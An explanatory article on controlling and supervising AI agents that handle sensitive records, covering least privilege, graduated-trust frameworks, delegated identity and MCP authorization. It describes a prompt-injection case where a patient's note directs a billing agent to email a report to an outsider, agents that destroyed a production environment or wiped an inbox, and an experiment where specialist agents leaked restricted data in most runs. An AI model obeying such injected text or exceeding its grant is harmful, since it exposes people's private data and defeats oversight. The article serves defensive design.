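# Access control and supervision of AI agents that handle sensitive data

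## AI agents, sensitive data and the basics of access control

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may use which data and what they may do with it. For most of its history, the user was either a person or a program whose steps a programmer had written in advance. An AI agent is a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools, which are other programs such as a database query or a mail service, so it fits neither category well. Organisations now let agents read medical, financial, personnel and customer records and act on their contents, so they must decide how much each agent may access, how to enforce that limit, and how to revoke the access.

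### How an agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. Surrounding software, called a harness, turns it into an agent by running a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this loop in its developer documentation, *How the agent loop works*. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model replies with text, a request to call a tool, or both. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to fix failing software tests but does not specify the steps. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass.

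The model can only request a tool call, and the harness determines whether the call runs. A rule in the harness, or in the service behind the tool, can therefore apply regardless of what the model writes. But blocking a call does not necessarily stop the agent. The model receives the rejection as the tool's result, and according to Anthropic it typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. If a rule blocks one way of reaching a record but not another, the agent may use the other.

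Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) counts the environment where an agent runs as a component, alongside the model, the harness and the tools, because the same agent can reach different data on a company laptop inside the company network than on a personal phone.

A hypothetical hospital has 50,000 patient accounts. Each month its billing agent prepares a report from 400 accounts the hospital has approved for this purpose, has a second agent review the draft, and emails the result to Alice, an outside auditor. The agent might start by querying the list of approved accounts, then open them one at a time. If one account has an odd balance, the agent might look up that patient's payment history, even though nobody planned that step.

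### What makes data sensitive

Billing records are sensitive partly because disclosure can hurt the people in them. The records show treatments as well as debts, and if an employer learns of a psychiatric admission, the disclosure cannot be undone. Besides unauthorised release, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists two other possible harms, unauthorised changes to information and unauthorised denial of its use. An agent that can both read and change an account can do all three.

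US law also restricts access to electronic health information. *Technical safeguards*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires hospitals to limit access to "those persons or software programs" that hold access rights, to record and examine activity in the systems that hold the data, and to verify that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be. Regulators issued the rule in 2003 and last amended it in 2013, so its coverage of software was not a response to AI agents.

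Some harm appears only when someone combines records. Suppose the hospital gives Alice the total debt of all 400 patients, and later the total for the same list with one patient removed. She can subtract to find that patient's debt, though neither figure names anyone. Saltzer and Schroeder already saw that a user might infer individual entries from a system that permits access only to statistics. Agents make the problem more pressing because people often use them to combine sources. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry, as an open question, how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated and whether the user has the right to see the aggregate. Permissions set separately for each source do not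 determine how sensitive the combined data is or who may see it.

The data also spreads as the agent works, and may end up in the text the model is processing, stored memories, tool outputs and logs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that these places need different protections, because an access rule on a document store doesn't protect a secret that someone has pasted into the model's instructions.

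### Authentication, authorization and audit

Computer security has a standard picture of a protected resource. A guard stands between the resource and whoever requests it, and lets through only the requests that the rules allow. The requester, whether a person or a program, is called a principal. Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, describes the basic mechanisms by the questions they answer:

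- Authentication: who is making this request, or who is getting this information?
- Authorization: who may perform which operations on this object?
- Audit: what did the guard decide, so that someone can later work out what happened and why?

When the billing agent requests an account, the database authenticates the agent using a credential, which is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. A valid credential here establishes only the agent's identity, so the database then checks whether the agent may read that account and records the decision.

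Administrators need some way to write the authorization rules without listing every principal against every record. Role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised in 1992, attaches permissions to jobs. As NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* explains, each user gets one or more roles and each role carries its privileges. A policy for the hospital could read:

*Members of the billing role may read patient accounts.*

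Attribute-based access control tests properties of the requester, the object, the operation and the circumstances. The example in NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC* lets nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. For the billing agent, the line could be:

*The billing agent may read accounts approved for this month's report until the report is filed.*

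The agent can access all 50,000 accounts under the role policy but only 400 under the attribute policy. A decision under the attribute policy can also change from one request to the next, for example if the hospital removes an account from the approved list. However, someone has to keep the approval marks correct. An administrator could narrow the role policy by creating a special role for the monthly report, but would then have to maintain that role's list of accounts.

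### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder recur throughout the work on agents. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. If the billing agent can read every account, an error could expose 125 times as many accounts as it could if the agent were limited to the approved 400.

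Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, not just the login or the first account in a batch. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update every remembered result when someone's authority changes. This matters for an agent that works for hours, since authority may change during the task.

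The same paper recommends that a system refuse access unless a rule permits it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block users, who report the problem, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let people in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Checking every access is still not enough if the system checks the wrong party's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident that gave this problem its name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which held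 both the statistics file and the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The operating system did check the compiler's access, and allowed it. Hardy argued that the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A program tricked in this way into using its own authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it.

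The confused deputy problem is harder to fix in language models. Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. (Jailbreaking, a related term, usually means getting a model to break its safety rules.) Suppose patients can add notes to their accounts, and one patient writes a note instructing the agent to send a copy of the finished report to a man named Bob. The patient has no authority to send hospital reports to anyone, but the agent can send mail, so if it obeys the note it becomes a confused deputy.

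*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, connects prompt injection to access control. Database software can keep commands and data apart, so it never executes a customer's name as a command. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it, and enforces no such boundary inside its prompt. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. Training and filtering may make an attack less likely to succeed, but a successful attacker could, at worst, do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. This is a strong practical argument for least privilege.

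### The billing agent's four boundaries

In their November 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang use a workflow much like the hospital's to show where authorization decisions occur. Four of their terms are useful here. Authority is everything an agent may access and cause, and a permission is one allowed operation on one resource or class of resources. A grant is the part of their authority that a user gives an agent for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive action or a wider grant.

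The monthly report has four points where data passes to a new recipient. One of them is optional, because the agent could analyse the accounts on the hospital's own machines instead of using a hosted service, which is software that another company runs on its own computers.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading accounts | Records go from the database to the billing agent | Read the 400 approved accounts |
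| Sharing the draft | The draft goes to the reviewing agent | Show this draft to that agent for review |
| Using a hosted service | Records or draft text go to another company | Disclose those inputs to that company |
| Emailing Alice | The report leaves the hospital | Send the reviewed report to Alice |

Permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. The billing agent may be allowed to read all 400 accounts but not to upload any of them to a charting service. The reviewing agent may be allowed to see the draft but not to open the accounts behind it or forward the draft to Alice. Having a mail tool does not give it the right to forward the draft because, as Zhou and Zhang put it, the availability of a tool shows only what an agent can invoke.

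Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of someone who gives income details to a tax adviser and expects the adviser not to pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They observed that computer systems able to attach such conditions to released information were rare and incomplete. An ordinary database check doesn't control what happens to a record after it leaves the database, so each later boundary the data crosses needs its own check, or the data needs labels that travel with it.

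### Why agents strain ordinary access control

An administrator can inspect a conventional program's code and list the operations it will perform, but an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants it authority. The billing agent learns that it needs a patient's payment history only after it has seen the odd balance. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable at deployment. A narrow grant will sometimes block legitimate work, while a broad one includes access that the task never uses. Organisations are likely to grant too much because, as Lampson said of security in general, people complain at once about too little access, but too much goes undetected until an audit or an obvious attack.

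Text that the agent reads can also influence what it does, and some of that influence is legitimate. If the hospital's directory lists a new email address for Alice, the agent should use it. If a note in a patient account contains a request to send Bob a copy, the agent should not comply. Zhou and Zhang separate these cases by the decisions each source has authority to influence. The agent can use the directory to decide where to reach a permitted recipient, which is a choice within the existing grant. Following the note would require a wider grant, which only someone with authority over the grant can give. Restricting the form of an answer does not solve this problem, because a bare "yes" to whether the draft may leave the hospital contains almost no information but can release the whole report. The system therefore has to know whether the source of that "yes" had the right to approve.

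An action can also take effect after the permission behind it has been revoked. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in the case of an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off may disrupt the work. An agent's work has more stages at which this can happen. If the hospital revokes the billing agent's access halfway through, the agent cannot open any more accounts, but it still has the contents of those it has read, and the reviewing agent may still be working on the draft. A message already queued with the mail service may go out unless that service cancels it, and revoking access does not recall a report that Alice has received.

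Zhou and Zhang add the case in which nobody knows whether the action happened, as when the mail service times out and the report may or may not have been sent. Services commonly prevent duplicates by giving each request an identifier that stays the same when a program tries again. But an agent may respond to the timeout by making a new plan, perhaps splitting the report into two messages or switching to another tool, and the service then has no identifier with which to detect the repeat. Revoking the grant blocks another attempt, but the hospital still has to check with the mail service whether the first one went through.

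## The supervised intern and permissions granted in steps

A hospital cannot know at first how careful a new billing clerk will be, so it gives the clerk access to a few accounts, has a supervisor check the work, and grants more access as the checks find fewer mistakes. Many people who advise companies on AI agents recommend the same approach for agents, since nobody can fully predict what an agent will do next. They often call the agent an intern.

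### From office advice to security advice

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, popularised the comparison in 2023 with *On-boarding your AI Intern*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing. The post was about chatbots that a person uses at a desk. Mollick advised readers to tell the model its job, give it tedious work of low importance, review the results, and point out mistakes as they would to a person. He wrote that learning what the model was good for would take at least five to ten hours of real use, and that very few tasks were ready to run unchecked. He called the comparison "a very loose analogy" and mentioned privacy only in passing.

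By November 2024 Mollick had second thoughts about the intern analogy. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer, reproduced a passage in which Mollick complained that it led people to use AI "in very constrained ways". Mollick now preferred to compare the model to a patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations and whose abilities are unclear. Security teams want constraint, however, and in 2026 the intern analogy became common in security advice. *Treat Your AI Agents Like Interns, Not Code* (2026), a blog post from the networking company Graphiant, opens with reports of agents that destroyed a production environment and wiped an executive's inbox. Mayank Upadhyay, the security chief of the data company Snowflake, told a press panel that agents "are a little bit like interns" (Cyber Magazine, 2026).

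In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) say that a person who treats an agent as an intern gives it context, inspects its work closely, corrects its mistakes and gradually widens its responsibilities. They list four other ways to treat an agent (as a tool, service provider, teammate or expert) and think the same agent may need different treatment on different tasks. A manager who keeps treating an agent as an intern may waste time checking work it already does reliably.

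The case for granting permissions this way rests on several premises. Mistakes in the restricted work of the trial period must do little damage, and the reviewer must be able to recognise bad work. Success on small tasks has to predict success on larger ones. The worker who later uses the wider access should be the same, in every way that matters, as the worker who earned it. The organisation must also be able to take the access back.

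### The Agentic Trust Framework

In February 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, published *The Agentic Trust Framework*, which turns the comparison into a procedure. Its author, Josh Woodruff, runs MassiveScale.AI, a company that sells help with adopting the framework. The framework builds on Zero Trust, a security approach in which no user or system gets access merely for being inside the company network. Woodruff named the four levels after job titles because he thinks that seeing agents as "digital employees" helps people recognize the risks.

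| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read authorised sources, analyse and report; change nothing and send nothing | Oversee continuously | Summarising documents, monitoring security logs |
| Junior | Recommend and draft; act only after approval | Approve every action | Drafting customer replies, preparing purchase orders |
| Senior | Carry out approved types of action, then notify people | Review notifications | Refunds within limits, sending scheduled reports |
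| Principal | Work independently in an approved domain and refer unusual cases to people | Set strategy | Responding to security incidents |

To move up, an agent must pass five gates.

| Gate | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 weeks at the current level; over 99% availability | 4 weeks; over 95% accuracy; over 99.5% availability | 8 weeks; over 99% accuracy; over 99.9% availability |
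| Security validation | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | The same, plus a penetration test | The same, plus adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success measures, a baseline and stakeholders' agreement | The same, plus a return-on-investment calculation | Same as for Senior |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | The same, with causes found and fixes verified | Same as for Senior |
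| Sign-off | Technical and business owners | The same, plus the security team | The same, plus the risk committee |

An agent could therefore go from Intern to Principal in 14 weeks. The Alliance describes the 95% threshold both as accuracy and as the share of recommendations that people accept. These are the same only if those people catch the errors.

Agents can also move down a level. Woodruff (2026), in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, says that any significant incident automatically demotes an agent. A summary by the compliance company RuleMesh, *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), gives more detailed rules. A critical incident at any level returns the agent to Intern, three minor incidents in one evaluation period lower it by one level, and changing the underlying model resets the evaluation.

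The Alliance illustrates the procedure with a healthcare IT operations team whose earlier automation had too many privileges and nearly caused an incident. The team started its new agent as an Intern. For two weeks the agent read operational data, wrote summaries and flagged possible problems, and people reviewed everything it produced. The team then promoted it to Junior, and for the next four weeks it proposed fixes, each of which needed a person's approval. The Alliance says that people approved more than 95% of the recommendations unchanged and that work went faster.

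The Alliance, which publishes the framework, is the only source for this case. Its account does not name the organisation, mention patient records or include the number of recommendations the agent made. That number matters because 95% of 40 would be much weaker evidence than 95% of 4,000. The agent never acted without approval in the period described, so the case provides little evidence about the Senior and Principal levels.

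The evidence that engineers can build such controls is better. Woodruff reports that two groups independently built implementations within 30 days of publication. One, led by a Microsoft architect, ran 11 agents for 11 days and made more than 7,000 governance decisions. In June the Alliance published *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which builds the framework into its wider guidance on governing agents. A hospital cannot learn from either development how often promoted agents later cause harm.

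### Amazon's scopes and tiers

The Alliance matches its four levels to the four scopes of *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) published in November 2025. The matrix separates agency (the range of actions a system may take) from autonomy (how far it decides and acts without a person). AWS illustrates the scopes with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1, the agent finds times when everyone is free, and a person books the meeting. In Scope 2, the agent proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves. In Scope 3, the user asks for a meeting and the agent books it without checking back. In Scope 4, the agent sees in the summary of an earlier meeting that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and it books the session without being asked.

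The lowest levels of the two frameworks match only loosely. A Scope 1 system follows fixed steps and does no planning, whereas the Alliance's Intern may be a full agent that is not allowed to change anything. Even with read-only access, the billing agent chooses its own steps when it decides to look up a patient's payment history. AWS also notes that a system can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but both increase together across its four scopes. A system with broad powers that needs approval for every step therefore does not clearly fit any of them.

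The two schemes differ more in what justifies a move upward. AWS advises organisations to advance as their own confidence and security capabilities mature, while the Alliance adds minimum times and thresholds for each agent. A later AWS article, *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, is closer to the Alliance's approach. It advises recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next, and using that evidence to widen autonomy for one type of operation at a time. A billing agent that has totalled balances correctly for a year would gain autonomy in that task but not in sending email. Some limits would stay regardless of the agent's record, because the consequences of certain actions are unacceptable.

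*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, also from AWS, describes software that automates the decision. The software scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions, weighting accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. Every agent starts in a probation tier where it can only read and list. It moves up only if its score stays above the threshold for the whole window, and moves down at once if its safety score falls below a fixed floor or the software detects an injected instruction. The separate safety floor prevents high scores on the other measures from offsetting a low safety score.

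### How much a clean record can show

Both the gates and the tiers treat a run of good behaviour as evidence about what comes next. Simple statistics show how strong that evidence can be. Suppose each action has the same probability *p* of causing an incident, independently of the others. The chance of *n* actions in a row without an incident is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the incident rate is the value of *p* at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance:

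(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Actions without an incident | Upper bound on the incident rate | Incidents this allows in 50,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 3,000 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 375 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 75 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

If opening one account counts as one action, the billing agent reaches 2,000 clean actions after five monthly reports. If the hospital then lets the agent work through all 50,000 accounts, that record is still consistent with 75 incidents, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. At 400 accounts a month, the agent would need 31 years to reach the 150,000 clean actions in the last row.

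The window of 50 actions in AWS's tiers looks short by this measure. Establishing an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 consecutive actions without an error. The Alliance's minimum times are set in weeks rather than actions, so an agent that prepares a monthly report could complete its two weeks as an Intern without preparing one.

The calculation also makes the agent look safer than it may be, because it treats each account as a separate trial. The 400 accounts in a report share the same instructions, tools and model, so one misunderstanding could affect all of them. If the hospital counts whole reports instead, it has only about three from the 14 weeks, and three clean reports are compatible with an incident rate as high as 63% per report. A clean record also means only that nobody noticed an incident, which is a serious limitation because sensitive data can be disclosed without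 anyone noticing.

All these figures assume that future actions will resemble past ones. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic where they did not. An agent there helped with production incidents by reading logs, running the incident channel in Slack and drafting the report afterwards. In November 2025 staff moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. For the first time, the agent then found the cause of a fault before the on-call engineer arrived and asked another agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so the existing controls held, but nobody could have predicted the request from the agent's record under the old model, however long and clean. Clinton concludes that organisations should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely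 on what they believe the current model cannot do.

RuleMesh's account of the framework deals with this by restarting the evaluation when the model changes, so evidence never accumulates for long. A hospital that changed models every six months would restart the billing agent's count after about 2,400 accounts. AWS's tiered design adds a test before release. After each change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions, the new version is run on trial cases that include prompt injection, and a single unauthorised tool call in those cases blocks the release.

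Promotion also changes the actions an agent takes. Months of reading data accurately are weak evidence that it will send data safely, because it has never had to choose a recipient. Its record is even less predictive when attackers are involved, since they choose their timing and wording and may wait until the agent has access to something worth stealing. A record therefore works best as evidence about the same kind of action under similar conditions. Fixed limits do not depend on the agent's record. If the database blocks access to every account outside the approved 400, the other 49,600 cannot be exposed through that database, even if the incident rate is high.

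### When read-only access is the main danger

The Alliance rates the Intern level as the lowest risk, with damage "limited to information disclosure, incorrect analysis, or resource consumption". This ranking suits an agent that manages servers, where the worst outcome is usually a destructive change. For an agent that handles patient accounts, the main harm is disclosure, which the ranking places at the lowest risk level. The hospital can restore a balance that an agent has altered, but it cannot undo a disclosure. *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, which AWS wrote for public bodies and other regulated organisations, similarly describes the risk of read-only systems (Scope 1) as limited because they cannot take direct action.

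An Intern cannot send messages, which closes the most obvious route for a leak, but others remain. If the model runs on another company's computers, each account the agent reads may go to that company. The agent's summaries may reach staff who have no right to see the accounts behind them. A note in a patient's account could also lead the agent to include details the report does not need. The Alliance requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal, and its rule on preventing injection becomes mandatory only at Junior, according to RuleMesh's summary. So an Intern could read thousands of records without having passed a test against hostile text.

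The framework does have controls on data. It restricts every agent to listed resources, and RuleMesh says that protection of personal and health information is mandatory at all four levels. Woodruff, who wrote the framework, is stricter in practice. *We Built the Most Secure AI Agent We Could*, his article in the newsletter Trusted Agent, describes a test agent at Intern level with a 13-step sales job. The agent could read an incoming enquiry after software had removed the private details, and could research the company from public sources, but it could not open the private file of past client work. Woodruff therefore limited which data the agent could read as well as what it could do, although the four levels rank agents only by what they can do.

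OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the approval controls what is sent, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and could disclose them by another permitted route. OpenAI recommends limiting both the data an agent can access and the external effects it can have. AWS's original matrix reflects this idea to a small extent, since a Scope 2 system may not access sensitive resources without a person's authorisation, though it may query data on its own.

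### Placing the billing agent on a grid

These two limits suggest a grid in place of a ladder, with the sensitivity of the data on one side and the power to act on the other. For the hospital it might look like this:

| | Reads and reports internally | Acts after a person approves | Acts without prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public data, such as the price list** | Summarises the prices | Publishes a new price list once a manager approves it | Publishes price changes on its own |
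| **Patient accounts** | Reads the 400 accounts and drafts the report | Emails the report to Alice once a manager approves it | Emails the report to Alice every month on its own |

The framework's four levels correspond to movement from left to right on the grid. Summarising documents is Intern work whether they are price lists or psychiatric bills, and sending scheduled reports is Senior work whoever receives them. The grid separates these cases by row. An agent that publishes the wrong price causes a nuisance the hospital can correct, so it may reasonably gain freedom after a modest trial. The billing agent belongs in the bottom row from its first day and needs tight limits even while it can only read.

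Its work also occupies more than one cell. Reading and drafting belong in the bottom left, and the email to Alice belongs in the bottom middle as long as a manager approves it. Sending the draft to an outside charting service would belong in the middle or on the right because patient data leaves the hospital, even if the software labels the service an analysis tool. A useful way to compare the cells is to ask, as OpenAI does, what is the most consequential thing the agent can complete before someone or something else makes an independent decision. In the bottom right, it can send the whole report to the wrong person.

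The hospital can still grant permissions in steps, but it needs separate reasons for widening the agent's access and for reducing supervision. It might start the agent on invented accounts, then let it read 20 real ones, then the 400, with a manager approving every email throughout. If the agent chose the correct recipients for a year, the hospital could justify checking messages to Alice's confirmed address less. The agent would still have no need for the other 49,600 accounts, because the monthly report does not use them. Trusted human clerks often accumulate such access over the years, but the hospital has no reason to let the agent do the same.

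## Whose authority an agent acts under

The patient database can limit the billing agent to 400 accounts only if it can distinguish the agent's requests from those of the staff who use the agent. That depends on which identity the agent signs in with. It can use a person's login, a service account (an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person), or a delegated identity that names both the agent and the user it works for.

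### Three identities for one agent

Suppose the hospital's billing manager, who may open all 50,000 accounts, gives the agent its task.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Who answers for it | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's login | Everything the manager can reach | The manager | The manager's name, whoever acted |
| A service account | Whatever the hospital assigns to the account, such as the 400 approved accounts | The account's owner, if the hospital has named one | The agent, but not who asked for the work |
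| A delegated identity | The part of the manager's access that the grant covers | Unclear if the manager is not watching | Both the agent and the manager |

If an agent uses a manager's login, the hospital can't narrow the agent's access without narrowing the manager's. If patient data leaks, the hospital can't tell from the log which of them opened the account.

A service account gives the agent its own permissions, separate from those of the person using it. This can make the agent a confused deputy if people with less access than the agent can give it instructions. For example, a clerk who isn't allowed to open psychiatric bills could ask the agent to summarise one, and the database would allow the read because the agent has permission. A service account is therefore safest when it does one job for a known group of people. Microsoft's security guidance from July 2026 recommends giving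 each agent a dedicated identity with a named owner and a documented purpose. The identity should stay the same from task to task, while extra permissions expire.

A delegated identity lets the database check both the user and the agent. The agent gets only the access that the user has and the grant includes, so the database denies the clerk's request for the psychiatric bill.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, argued in July 2026 that accountability is least clear when an agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems that the person is not watching. Clinton places this arrangement in the middle of a spectrum. At one end is a service account that does a single job with no human identity attached. At the other is an employee at a keyboard, who answers for what an agent does with the employee's credentials. Clinton places everything Anthropic deploys at one of these two ends.

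The delegated log is the fullest of the three, but it is still ambiguous because it records whose authority the agent used, not whether that person wanted the action. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, notes that the usual sign-in standard records the user's consent once, while the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never imagined. The manager could fairly say, "I approved a report, not this email." The ambiguity comes at least as much from the lack of supervision as from the form of the identity. Clinton puts Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, at the human end, but it increasingly runs in the cloud, where its user may not be watching either.

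The monthly report runs on a schedule with no user present, so a service account with a named owner suits it. A delegated identity is better for a clerk's one-off question about an account, provided the hospital has decided beforehand who is accountable for the result.

### How a program proves its identity

A service account needs a credential, and if the hospital stores a password in a configuration file, anyone who copies the password can pose as the agent. Workload identity replaces the stored password with a short-lived credential that the hospital's infrastructure issues to a running program. The best-known standard for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which came from cloud computing.

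Under SPIFFE, a program requests an identity from local software. That software checks facts about the program, such as which machine it is on and which system account started it. If the facts match a registered entry, the program receives a signed document containing its SPIFFE ID, a structured name that begins with the organisation's domain. Other services can verify the signature without prior contact with the program. The document soon expires, and the software renews it automatically.

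A SPIFFE document identifies only the program that is running. A billing agent that has followed instructions in a patient's malicious note still holds a valid document. The document also does not name the user, so two copies of the agent working for two clerks may present the same ID. A delegated request must therefore also identify the user for whom the agent is acting.

### A delegated request, step by step

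OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program use someone's account on a service without learning the password. The program instead receives an access token that limits what it may do. OAuth 2.1 combines the older OAuth 2.0 with later security fixes and is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, bases its authorization rules on OAuth 2.1.

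Suppose a clerk asks the agent for the balance on one approved account. The hospital offers the patient database through an MCP tool server that the agent has never used. Under the July 2026 revision, which Dissanayaka traces in detail, the request runs as follows:

1. **Discovery.** The agent's software contacts the tool server without a token. The server refuses and points to the authorization server it trusts, which is the system that signs users in and issues tokens. It may also name the scopes required. A scope is a named permission, such as "read accounts".
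2. **Sign-in.** The software opens a browser page at the authorization server, where the clerk signs in. The agent never handles the password.
3. **Consent.** The authorization server asks the clerk to agree to the requested scopes.
4. **Token.** The authorization server sends back a one-time code, which the software exchanges for a token. The exchange also requires a secret that the software generated at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it. The token should expire soon, and it names this tool server as the only place to use it.
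5. **The tool server's check.** On every call, the server confirms that the token is valid, has not expired, was meant for this server and covers the operation.
6. **The service's check.** The tool server then calls the patient database. It may not forward the clerk's token, so it obtains a credential of its own, and the database makes its own decision about that credential.

Naming one server in the token prevents that server from using the token to access another. Otherwise, a malicious charting server could easily take the token the agent sent it and present it to the patient-records server, which might accept it if both servers trusted the same authorization server. The software around the model holds the token and can keep it out of the sandbox where the agent runs.

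The user's identity can be lost at the last step. If the database receives only the tool server's credential, it cannot apply the clerk's limits and must rely on the tool server to do so. Another IETF standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, can prevent this by letting the tool server trade the clerk's token for a new one, addressed to the database, that names the clerk as the subject and the program as the actor. MCP's core rules do not require this exchange. Microsoft recommends that every downstream service check roles and scope again on each call, which a service can do properly only if it receives the user's identity.

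If the agent later tries to correct the balance, the tool server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The software can then ask for a new token, which may require the clerk's consent again. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells the software to request its earlier scopes together with the new one, so that the agent keeps the permissions it still needs. Access therefore widens only when an operation needs it, but the procedure has no step that narrows it afterwards. Microsoft recommends returning to the minimal role when the work is done.

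### The state of the standards

MCP makes authorization optional. Its authorization rules cover tool servers reached over a network. A server that runs on the user's machine and exchanges text directly with the agent's software instead takes its credentials from its environment. The rules have also changed quickly, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. A hospital that connects its agent to an "MCP-compatible" tool still has to find out which revision the tool follows and whether it checks tokens at all.

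For companies, the largest recent change is that administrators can consent to an agent's access on employees' behalf. In June, Carleton (2026) announced that Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension for this purpose, was stable. Administrators use the company's identity provider, the system that handles its logins, to set which tool servers each group of staff may use. When an employee signs in, the identity provider issues a signed grant, which the agent's software exchanges for a token at each server's authorization server. The employee sees no consent screen. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude products and several tool makers, including Atlassian and Figma, also support it. The format of the signed grant is still an IETF draft.

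The extension addresses "consent fatigue", which Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* describes as people blindly approving requests when they face them constantly. But it also changes whose decision the token represents. A clerk may have agreed only to sign in, so the administrator who enabled the server shares responsibility for what the agent can reach through it.

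None of this makes scopes precise. Zhou and Zhang observe that MCP and the similar Agent-to-Agent protocol standardise coarse scopes, while research systems tie authority to particular operations. They give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records that policy correctly, then issues a token that allows the agent to send mail. The mail service can validate the token perfectly and still deliver the summary to Bob, because the limits on recipient and content disappeared when the policy became a token. If *P* is the set of effects that the user approved and *E* is the set that the tokens and checks together allow, the requirement is

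*E* ⊆ *P*.

Mail to Bob is in *E* but not in *P*. The hospital must either add the missing limits to the mail service's own checks or enforce them before the request reaches the service.

### When the user's limits do not travel

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used *EAIR*, a set of simulated workplaces for studying failures between agents, to measure what agents do when a request arrives without the user's permissions attached. In the delegation experiment, an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant, which can read only a public directory, passes the question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist can open the full record, including four fields the employee is not allowed to see, and the assistant relays the specialist's answer.

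Ten models each ran the task three times in each of the three departments, for a total of 90 runs. The conditions favoured a leak. The specialist received the question without the employee's permissions and was instructed to trust its colleague and give complete answers. The database tool did not hide restricted fields, and those fields were relevant to the question. The specialist had one safeguard, a tool for putting questions to the delegating side. The replies were drawn from the signed-in session and stated who the employee was and what that person was allowed to see.

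Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs (78%), as judged by a language model that had to quote its evidence. Each model had nine runs, and the number with leaks ranged from one to all nine. One employee asked about a project's third-quarter budget and received a supplier's sealed bid of $2,437,910. A search for secret codes planted in the restricted fields found only 32 of the leaks, because the agents often paraphrased.

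Specialists used the question tool in only six runs, always after they had opened the record, and never to ask what the employee was allowed to see. No answer from human resources revealed a salary, but 21 of 30 revealed performance ratings. The models apparently treated some information as private, but what they withheld did not match the employee's actual permissions.

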